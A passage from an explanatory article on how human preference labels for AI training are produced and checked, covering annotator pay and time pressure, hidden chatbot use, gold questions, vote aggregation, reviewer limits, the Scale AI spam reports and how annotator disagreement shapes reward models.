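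Annotators can respond to a tight time limit in ways that affect the labels very differently. Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's feature, turned off the tracking software while he read instructions, and when he ran over the limit, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid. The developer got careful work, but the unpaid time lowered Chris's effective hourly rate. For example, if a task takes five hours but has a limit of 3.5, someone paid $50 an hour earns $175, or $35 for each hour worked.

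Working off the clock also makes the vendor's time records inaccurate. A manager who sees that Chris logged 3.5 hours has no reason to think the limit is too short, and may cut it again. Annotators who report their hours honestly then look slow. If the vendor replaces the slowest, it will gradually select for people who hide their hours or take shortcuts.

Monitoring software can discourage careful reading more directly. Insightful, the program that tracked Chris, recorded his working time to the second and showed a prompt to check that he was still working if he didn't type for several minutes. The vendor could deduct time that the program classified as unproductive. An annotator who reads a long contract before judging an AI's summary of it may not type for ten minutes, so she has an incentive to start writing before she has finished reading.

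Scarce work gives annotators another reason to hurry. On one of Katya's projects, a manager would announce that new tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone would drop what they were doing and race through the tasks as a progress bar fell to zero. If 100 annotators share 600 tasks, are paid by the task and spend 30 minutes on each, everyone completes six. If one of them cuts her time to 18 minutes, she finishes about ten before the tasks run out and earns about two thirds more than her colleagues.

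The timing of the work may also affect annotators' judgement. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) includes an extract from Dzieza's feature in which new work arrives at seven in the evening. One worker asks how long it will last because she wants to know whether she can sleep. Nobody answers, so her colleagues swap tips for staying awake. Tired people probably make more mistakes and rely more on how an answer looks, though nobody in the feature measured this.

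These accounts come from about 30 people, many of whom worked for the same vendor, but a survey of 160 data workers in the United States suggests that the complaint about short time limits is more widespread. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) reports that more than half of the workers given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

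Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Counting three unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce that to $13.59 an hour, and counting eight would reduce it to $11.76.

AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Alphabet and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group, so both have an interest in showing that conditions are poor. People with complaints may also have been more likely to respond. The survey covers data work in general, not just preference labeling, and it records what workers thought about their accuracy without testing it. Still, workers are well placed to notice when they haven't had time to check their work.

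Outlier contractors can lose pay when they run out of time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Workers say that when the timer expires, they can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they earn nothing if the extra time also runs out. One teacher spent two hours reworking a document. The system flagged two problems, and she fixed one but ran out of time before she could identify the other.

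An annotator with ten minutes left and two hours' pay at stake has good reason to make any change that might satisfy the automatic check. She cares much less about whether the change improves the document.

When annotators aren't paid to learn the guidelines, those who study them earn less per hour than those who skim them, and the gap grows when the guidelines change often. A British contractor told AlgorithmWatch that he had done 36 hours of paid work in three months and 12 hours of unpaid training, which cut his effective rate from $15 to $11.25 an hour.

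Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about pay. Its general manager has described the work as a flexible, low-commitment way to earn extra income, and said that tens of thousands of people had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from it in a year. Some contractors value that flexibility. The data companies told Dzieza that they need tracking software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, and Mint reports that Mercor gave the Wall Street Journal similar reasons. The concern is reasonable, because a company that pays strangers by the hour to work at home will sometimes pay for hours they didn't work.

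Monitoring and insecurity can even improve the work. In the proofreading experiment, workers found more typos when they thought they might not be paid, but they believed that payment depended on how many typos they found. Many of the people Dzieza interviewed feared losing their jobs for being slow, and that fear encourages them to check less. Others couldn't tell what the vendor wanted. In an extract published by Longreads, Dzieza writes that each platform has a "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics", so an annotator may not know how much care she can take.

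### When annotators ask a chatbot

After her limit fell to 3.5 hours, the retail expert switched off the tracking software, pasted her request into Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

Data companies strictly forbid annotators from using chatbots, because they charge clients for human expertise. But a chatbot is the most tempting shortcut, because it writes a plausible rubric in seconds and can pass checks that would catch a tired person who was guessing.

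Crowd workers adopted chatbots quickly. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognize AI-written summaries, the researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Most of these workers were presumably saving time on a task that paid the same however they did it.

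In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another. When workers were asked not to use AI, their summaries contained less of the essential information, so a buyer who enforces a ban may get more work written by people but of somewhat lower quality.

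These rates don't tell us how common the practice is among the experts who now do much of the labeling. Chatbots summarize especially well, while experts may face harder tasks, contracts that forbid AI, and dismissal if caught. The evidence from expert work consists of reports that don't give a rate. Mercor's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, according to Mint. Contractors for OpenAI have lost their jobs for it. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to filter out AI-written material. Even a rate based on the people who were caught would miss those who hid it well.

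When an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer, the label reflects the chatbot's tendencies instead of her judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large collection of preference labels, reports that different language models showed strong biases when they acted as annotators. A commissioning team that knew which model had produced a label could test that model and correct for its biases, but it has no reason to do so when an annotator uses one secretly.

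Secret chatbot use also undermines majority voting. Suppose three people judge each item, and each independently has a 30% chance of copying the same chatbot, which gives them all the same answer. In 21.6% of votes, at least two of them will copy it, so its answer will win whatever the third person thinks, and the result will be recorded as a human majority. If that chatbot learned through RLHF to prefer long, confident answers, the new model can learn the same preference as though people had expressed it again.

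The damage is greatest where the developer is paying for something that models lack. The retail expert was hired to find requests that a model would get wrong in ways only someone who has run a shop would notice, such as an odd mistake about stock levels. A chatbot is less likely to suggest these than requests already known to be difficult for chatbots.

The companies also worry about model collapse, the gradual decline in quality that can result from training AI on AI-generated data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, however, people working with language models produced better labels than people working alone, particularly on questions with objective answers. Some developers deliberately use AI labels for this reason, but they choose the model and can check its work. An annotator in a hurry uses whichever model is at hand, and her employer's rules give her good reason not to mention it.

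Chatbot use is hard to detect reliably, partly because many labels include no text to examine. A click on answer A looks the same whether the annotator read both answers or asked a chatbot which was better. Rubrics and written critiques can be checked for chatbot text, but an annotator can have another chatbot rewrite them, as the retail expert did. Recorded keystrokes can reveal pasted text, but not an answer that someone reads on her phone and types out. Tracking software records only what happens on the computer it runs on, and only while it is switched on.

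Even a fairly accurate detector would flag many honest people. If 100 of 1,000 critiques are written by AI, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will flag 80 AI-written critiques and 45 human ones, so 36% of its flags are false. If annotators learn to disguise AI-written text and the detector then catches only 20% of it, the share of false flags rises to 69%. A vendor that dismissed everyone flagged at that point would mostly lose people who had done the work themselves.

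## How does quality control find bad work, and what does it miss?

A vendor with thousands of annotators can't redo all their work, so it tests people before they start, hides questions with known answers among the tasks, gives the same item to several people, and pays reviewers to look over the results. These checks are good at catching people who guess or can't do the job at all, but much worse at catching a competent annotator's mistakes on hard cases, which are often what developers hire experts to judge.

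### Entry tests

A vendor might give applicants ten questions with known answers and admit those who get at least eight right. An applicant who is right 60% of the time passes with probability

45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

where the three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. An applicant who is right 90% of the time fails about 7% of the time.

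The harm from lucky passes depends on who applies. If half the applicants are right 60% of the time and the other half 90%, only 15% of those who pass are weak. If a well-advertised job attracts nine weak applicants for every strong one, 62% of those who pass are weak. Retakes make this worse, because a weak applicant who gets three attempts with new questions has a 42% chance of passing at least once. If the test had 40 questions and the same 80% pass mark, only 0.6% of weak applicants would pass and fewer than 2% of strong ones would fail. But someone would have to write and check 30 more questions, and good applicants may not bother to finish.

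An entry test is also useful only if the person who passes it does the work, which isn't the case with the rented accounts that AlgorithmWatch found. Even someone who passed the test themselves may take less care afterwards. Vendors therefore keep testing people while they work.

### Gold questions

If annotators can't tell which tasks are gold questions, their scores on them should indicate how well they do on the rest.

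Gold questions reveal little about an annotator until that person has done many tasks. If 5% of tasks are gold, an annotator sees ten gold questions in 200 tasks, and someone who leaves after 50 tasks has seen only two or three. With so few questions, one slip can decide the result. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people label German TikTok comments and mixed in checks that told them which answers to select. It dropped an annotator who passed two of three checks in the entry test, because it required 80%. With three checks, that threshold means passing all of them. A careful person who passes 95% of such checks would still fail at least one of three about 14% of the time.

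Another annotator in the same study passed the checks but barely agreed with colleagues on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of 0.13, and the researchers dropped this person too. The checks could show that the annotator was reading the comments, but not whether they were judging them well.

Gold questions are especially hard to write for preferences. For the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators chose among four responses according to their own opinions, so no honest choice could be wrong. To test attention, the researchers included tasks where only one response had anything to do with the prompt. If the prompt asked for a high school science essay, the other three might be about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke.

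The researchers removed anyone who failed these tests at least twice. They also divided annotators into groups of 500 and let a group start the main work only after it passed at least 85% of its tests. Someone who picks at random passes a quarter of the time. If everyone took one test, a group could contain 100 people picking at random and still reach 85%, as long as the other 400 made no mistakes. Someone who reads only the first line of each response can also pass.

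Annotators may also learn to recognize gold questions. If 1,000 annotators each see five questions from a set of 100, each gold question appears 50 times, while an ordinary item may appear only once or a few times. Annotators who share what they have seen can spot the repeated questions, answer those carefully and rush the rest. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that a group of workers can easily exploit the limited size of a gold set in this way. A vendor can make this harder by replacing gold questions often, but each new question needs a reliable answer.

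Vendors can also use known answers to teach annotators. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports an experiment in which workers drew boxes around objects in images. Showing them some of the gold answers, with further refinements, improved the accuracy of their boxes by 7%. But once an annotator has seen an answer, the vendor can't use that question to test her.

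### Majority votes

Asking several people to judge the same item doesn't require an answer key. If three independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or 78% of the time. This improvement of 8 percentage points triples the number of labels the team has to buy.

A team can save some of that money by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, similarly collected at least two annotations for each training item and more when there was no clear majority. Two annotators who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items, so the team needs a third label for the other 42%. This averages 2.42 labels per item instead of 3 and always gives the same majority answer as asking three people from the start.

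Teams sometimes discard disputed items instead. With the same three annotators, keeping only unanimous items would raise accuracy to 93% but leave only 37% of them. *Omni-Reward* (2025), whose annotators were a small group of PhD students, dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators couldn't agree on the better output. Some of those samples were probably just hard to judge, but discarding disputed items can also remove valid minority judgements, which the next section discusses.

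A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most annotators share. If a team knows nothing about how annotators' errors are related, no way of combining the labels is guaranteed to beat the single most accurate annotator, according to research cited in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023).

### Giving better annotators more weight

A majority vote counts everyone equally, even if one annotator is much more accurate than the others. When errors are independent and both answers are equally likely in advance, the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability p is the log-odds

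weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

If one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A and two who are right 60% of the time choose B, A wins the weighted vote by 2.20 to 0.81. The probability that A is right is 9 / (9 + 1.5 × 1.5), or 80%. It would take six of the 60% annotators to outvote the first. A vote from someone who guesses at random has no weight, and a vote from someone who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the other answer.

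The difficulty is that the team doesn't know how accurate each annotator is. It can estimate this from gold questions, but in 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that needs none. They wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, and their method has been "a workhorse for crowdsourcing" ever since, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to combine labels of video clips, breaks it into four steps:

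1. Estimate the right answer for each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate how often each annotator is wrong.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the most likely answer for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

*SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a version for items with two possible answers, in which the third step gives each answer a probability instead of choosing one. If an answer has a 61% chance of being right, an annotator who chose it gets credit for 0.61 of a correct answer when the algorithm recalculates her accuracy.

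In an invented example, Nina, Omar and Paul each judge the same 100 pairs, and the two possible answers are equally common. All three agree on 50 of the pairs. Nina is outvoted on 5, Omar on 20 and Paul on 25.

| Stage | Nina's estimated accuracy | Omar's | Paul's | Chance that Nina is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 95% | 80% | 75% | 61% |
| One round later | 96% | 77% | 71% | 72% |
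| After many rounds | 100% | 75% | 70% | 100% |

Nina's first weight is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, which is more than Omar and Paul's combined weight of 2.48. The algorithm therefore reverses the majority on the five pairs where she disagreed with both of them. This makes her look more accurate, so she gets more weight in the next round, until the algorithm treats her as never wrong.

Nina is rated the most accurate even though nobody has checked her answers against the truth. The rating comes from agreement: Omar agrees with her on 75% of pairs and Paul on 70%, but they agree with each other on only 55%. If the three make independent mistakes, this is good evidence that the rating is right, because two people are unlikely to keep agreeing with a third by accident.

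The full method estimates a separate error rate for each correct label. This matters when annotators lean one way, for example by marking too many answers as harmful. Someone who marks every answer as harmful catches all the harmful ones but also flags all the harmless ones, so her votes don't help the algorithm distinguish between them.

The method assumes that annotators behave the same way throughout and that their responses depend only on the true answer, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. It doesn't allow for an annotator who gets tired, or for a pharmacist who is excellent on drug interactions but weak on contract law. Its estimates are also only locally optimal, according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), so a very different set of estimates could fit the labels better. And it needs several people's labels on the same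 items, so teams that collect one label per comparison can't use it.

### When annotators share a mistake

Shared errors are a bigger problem for Dawid and Skene's method, because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. For example, five annotators might be asked to choose the more accurate of two medical answers. Two are pharmacists who are each right 90% of the time. The other three always choose the longer answer, which is the more accurate one 60% of the time.

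The three outvote the pharmacists on every pair, so the algorithm starts by treating the longer answer as correct every time. It calculates that the three are 100% accurate and that each pharmacist is right only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. From then on the three have unlimited weight and the pharmacists almost none. The final labels are right 60% of the time, whereas either pharmacist alone would have been right 90% of the time.

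Even knowing each annotator's exact accuracy doesn't always help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data and their prompts. A method that assumes the judges make errors independently counts those two judges' agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the wrong answer, even when the researchers supply the judges' true error rates.

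Votes alone also can't show whether everyone has the answers backwards. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that a model fits the labels equally well if the two true answers are swapped and each annotator's error rates are swapped to match. To tell which version is right, a team needs outside knowledge, such as confidence that a particular annotator is right more often than wrong.

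If a team can get reliable error rates from gold questions, it can correct some results even when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose annotators flag 80% of harmful answers, 10% of harmless ones, and 24% of all answers. The true share of harmful answers is then (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. This calculation doesn't identify which answers are harmful, and it can fail if the error rates vary by subject, for instance because annotators miss more harm in medical answers.

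A vendor can look for shared errors by checking whether annotators agree too often. Two independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time should agree on about 82% of two-way choices. If they agree on 98%, they are probably copying each other, using the same chatbot or following the same shortcut. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, covers methods that detect unusually strong correlations between workers' ratings, and others that plant known answers to expose groups who share answers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proposes a method that works even if most workers are unreliable and collude, as long as some give honest, independent ratings. But the commissioning team still has to spend some time judging a few items itself.

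### Reviewers

A good reviewer can find mistakes that votes don't reveal, because she can open a source, redo a calculation or ask the annotator for a reason. The five experts who built *Finch* (2025), a test of AI systems on finance and accounting work, usually had two people review each task that another had proposed. They revised about 40% of the tasks at least once, and more than 20 tasks went through three or more rounds. They also discussed difficult cases as a group. The whole process took more than 700 hours of expert work.

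Vendors' reviewers may have much less time. If a reviewer oversees 20 annotators who each complete 15 tasks in an eight-hour day, she receives 300 tasks. To check them all in eight hours, she can spend only 1.6 minutes on each, compared with the annotator's 32. That may be enough to notice missing sections or bad formatting, but probably not to check a legal citation. If she instead checks 5% of the tasks, she can spend 32 minutes on each. But then she sees about four tasks a week from each annotator, so if a tenth of someone's work is bad, she has only a 34% chance of seeing any of it that week.

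A rushed reviewer can make good work worse. If annotators are right 85% of the time and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time replaces their answers with her own, the final labels are 70% accurate. A reviewer who usually accepts what she is shown does less damage, but finds few errors. *PrivacyAlign* addressed a similar problem by having annotators record a judgement before they saw an AI-written comparison of the responses, so that they could use the comparison to correct oversights without it influencing their first answer.

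Requiring written reasons gives reviewers more to examine. The Community Alignment researchers asked annotators to explain 28% of their choices during the main collection, and trained staff audited the explanations for quality. They removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. In total, they removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks, while about 3,600 people took part in the project.

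Software can extend this kind of review to every explanation. *PrivacyAlign* used a language model to score how specific the explanations were and flag poor ones. People then reviewed the annotators with many flags and, when they confirmed that an annotator's work was poor, removed all of it. But a chatbot can produce very specific explanations, so an annotator who secretly uses one may score well.

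Reviewers also try to spot chatbot use. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI. Reviewers must not use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable", and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. A careful writer who works fast and uses em dashes could match that pattern without using a chatbot.

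One contractor told Cox that colleagues often post examples on Slack and ask, "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. The colleagues may be right, but they can't tell how often they accuse an honest colleague without examples whose origin they know. Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in detection tools and removes experts as soon as it confirms they used AI on a task.

### Bulba Experts

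The best-documented failure of these checks involves Bulba Experts, a Scale AI program that helped train Google's AI systems. Scale was supposed to staff the program with authorities in relevant fields, but internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 describe a flood of "spam" from contributors, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT. The magazine Inc. reported on the documents in June 2025, and Landymore summarizes its findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

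Clients required contributors to have certain degrees, but a former manager who reviewed and approved work for Remotasks, Scale's platform, told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into one group, and that there weren't enough people to track them down. Former contractors said many spammers still got paid. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

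Scale's countermeasures were crude. The company advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, the kind of AI detector that OpenAI's reviewers are now told not to use. In memos, it also told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a ban excludes honest annotators in those countries and misses anyone who hides their location with a VPN.

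A Scale spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." Internal complaints about spam do show that Scale was finding some of it. But the published accounts don't include figures for what share of the work was spam or how much of it reached Google, and they contain no evidence that it affected Google's models. Landymore speculates that spam could help explain errors in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above search results, but nothing in the documents he describes supports this.

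The same month, Business Insider found that Scale had left files about its contractors open to anyone with the link. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that spreadsheets listed people's personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was called "Good and Bad Folks", and others named contractors Scale had "mistakenly banned".

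The files confirm that Scale sorted its workers by quality and sometimes punished the wrong ones. Ticong doesn't explain what evidence staff needed to call someone a cheat, or how often they were wrong. Outsiders could edit some of the files, so the labels on workers may not have been secure, although there is no report that anyone changed them. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. It later responded to privacy complaints by saying it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

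### Why the checks work best on easy questions

Better staffing and security would have stopped much of the Bulba spam, but they would not have solved a problem common to all these methods. Each method checks a label against an answer key or another person's opinion. On easy questions, a mismatch usually means the labeler made a mistake, but on hard ones the key or the other person may be wrong.

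Vendors tend to choose easy gold questions because they can trust the answers. Suppose a vendor turns a pair into a gold question only if five trial annotators all choose the same answer. An easy pair, on which 95% of annotators would agree, passes this test 77% of the time. A close pair, on which annotators would split 60 to 40, passes only 9% of the time. When a close pair does pass, there is a 12% chance that all five chose the less popular answer, which the vendor then treats as correct.

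Scores on easy gold questions are a poor measure of how well someone handles harder ones. Two annotators might each be right 95% of the time on easy pairs, while on close pairs one is right 80% of the time and the other 55%, barely better than guessing. If every gold question is easy, they get about the same score, and the vendor can't tell from it which annotator is better.

Harder gold questions would separate these two annotators, but only if the answer key is right. If the key to the entry test had two wrong answers out of ten, an expert who is right 90% of the time on two-way choices would fail about half the time, instead of 7%. Scale AI estimated a similar error rate, about 20%, for Humanity's Last Exam. An applicant who shares the mistakes of whoever wrote the key can still get full marks.

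*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that many preferences have no correct answer, and it can also be hard to measure how label quality affects the trained model. A team can still repeat some items to see whether annotators give the same answer twice, although someone who consistently applies a bad rule will pass. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating 5% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that annotators don't just remember their answers. On a job with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, this adds $250 to a cost of $5,000.

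A team that doesn't filter annotators by agreement can still remove the worst ones. Anthropic's researchers banned a small number of crowdworkers whose data was very poor, according to Coyne.

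## Is disagreement between annotators error or information?

Most quality checks treat disagreement as a sign of a mistake, which makes sense when an item has a right answer. But annotators also judge whether a joke is offensive or whether advice to a grieving user is too blunt, and careful people can disagree about these for good reasons.

### Four ways to get the same split

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her widowed father wants to move in with her and she doesn't want him to. Response A helps her refuse kindly, and Response B asks her to consider what she owes him. Of 1,000 annotators, 600 choose A. The table gives four possible explanations, with invented numbers.

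| Source of the split | How 600 people come to choose A | Share who would give the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Everyone who reads the responses prefers A, but 800 people click at random | 60% |
| Ambiguous task | The guidelines ask for the more "supportive" response. 600 people think of supporting her decision, and 400 of supporting her family | 100% |
| Different values | 600 people put her independence first, and 400 her duty to her father | 100% |
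| No settled opinion | Each person would choose A 60% of the time, depending on what comes to mind | 52% |

All four causes of disagreement produce the same labels, so a majority vote or a reward model treats them alike, but the team should respond to each differently. It should replace annotators who don't read the items, rewrite unclear guidelines, and decide whose values the chatbot should follow if annotators' values differ. If nobody has a settled opinion, leaving the item out may be best.

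Asking the same annotators the same questions again narrows down the possible reasons for their disagreement. Careless annotators and those with no settled opinion both contradict themselves, but careless ones also do so on easy items. Repetition can't distinguish an ambiguous task from a difference in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Someone who always takes it to mean informative will answer consistently each time, so the team has to ask her how she understood the word.

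The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political questions more than once gave essentially random answers. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results substantially. Preference labeling often has no such option, so annotators must choose even when they have no preference.

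Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that whether a team should keep or resolve disagreement depends partly on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement means someone has made an error. If they judge whether a sentence is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, so the spread of answers is part of the result. Even on subjective tasks, people misread instructions and lose concentration, so Kraus and Kroll don't recommend keeping every label.

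They also warn against tightening definitions until everyone agrees. They describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programs by violence with high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Although the annotators had applied the definitions consistently, few viewers would have accepted that grouping.

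### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's values, mood, or reading of the guidelines. They prove that when hidden context affects the labels, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another.

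Borda count can pick a different winner from a majority vote. If 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, a majority vote picks A and Borda count picks B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from each annotator in the 55% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from each annotator in the 45% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average points | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it wins every head-to-head vote. But B has the highest Borda score because it beats C every time.

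A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't reproduce all three head-to-head results. The best-fitting scores instead match each response's total number of wins. If annotators compare every pair equally often, B wins 72.5% of its comparisons and A wins 55%. The fitted scores put B about 0.53 points above A, so the model predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, when 45% actually do.

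B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of annotators rank A last. But the developer probably never decided to use this rule, and its results depend on which responses the team compares. If the team left C out, the reward model would rank A above B, even though no annotator had changed their mind about either.

Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If two thirds of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 1.08 and A would win. Paid annotators usually have little to gain from this, but people who vote on a public website might care which answers a chatbot gives.

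Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% have high incomes and would rather read something else. If the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to everyone else, including it benefits customers by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points. But 80% of customers prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

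Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences can be dangerous too, since a small group may feel strongly about something harmful. Careless labeling is a much milder problem, because random noise that affects every response alike normally doesn't change the ranking by average benefit.

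They also demonstrated the problem of hidden context with real labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For half of these labels, annotators chose the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and another on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined one 25%.

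The harmlessness model picked the more helpful response to ordinary requests only half the time, no better than chance, so a developer needs both kinds of label. But the combined reward model had no information about which question each annotator had answered, so annotators who followed their instructions perfectly could still have given it contradictory labels.

### People who disagree with themselves

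Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unsettled opinions in two existing datasets. One came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored the responses. The researchers found 44 cases where the same person had given the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points.

They judged that in 25 of these cases the person had no real opinion to report. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. Someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.

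These 44 cases are examples of inconsistency, but they don't show how common it is. For near-identical prompts in PRISM, the paper reports an inconsistency rate of 20% in its main text and 55% in its appendix. Participants also scored several responses to the same message, so the greeting may have received a 10 next to better greetings and a 100 next to worse ones.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, had 100 annotators rate how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be, from 0 to 100. It included three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent but differently worded. Annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

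### Would stricter filtering help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13 points. This initially seems like a strong argument for stricter filtering.

Both numbers probably overstate the effect. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing one half would change the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

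The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, counting ratings above 50 as a yes. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%, which could be 17 of about 91 prompts or the combined 28 of about 150. In the second case, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

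A bigger problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency. They grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. They didn't have annotators rate the same prompt twice. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for instructions will look less consistent than someone who gives everything on the subject a 90. Some of the annotators classed as inconsistent may therefore have been reading more carefully.

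The consistent half also rated requests as more harmful, so a reward model trained only on their ratings would probably favor refusing more requests. Developers would disagree about whether that is desirable, and the study has no independent answers to show which ratings were right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

The results therefore show that filtering matters, but not that stricter filtering is better. A vendor that drops inconsistent annotators to remove noise may also change what the model treats as harmful. Consistency varied gradually across annotators, with no obvious cutoff, and their demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted it.

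### What teams lose by discarding disputed labels

Teams sometimes filter items instead of people, keeping only the items annotators agree on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One set had high agreement, one had low agreement, one covered a range of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. They checked how closely each model's scores followed experts' ratings of other summaries. In the table, 1 means that the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

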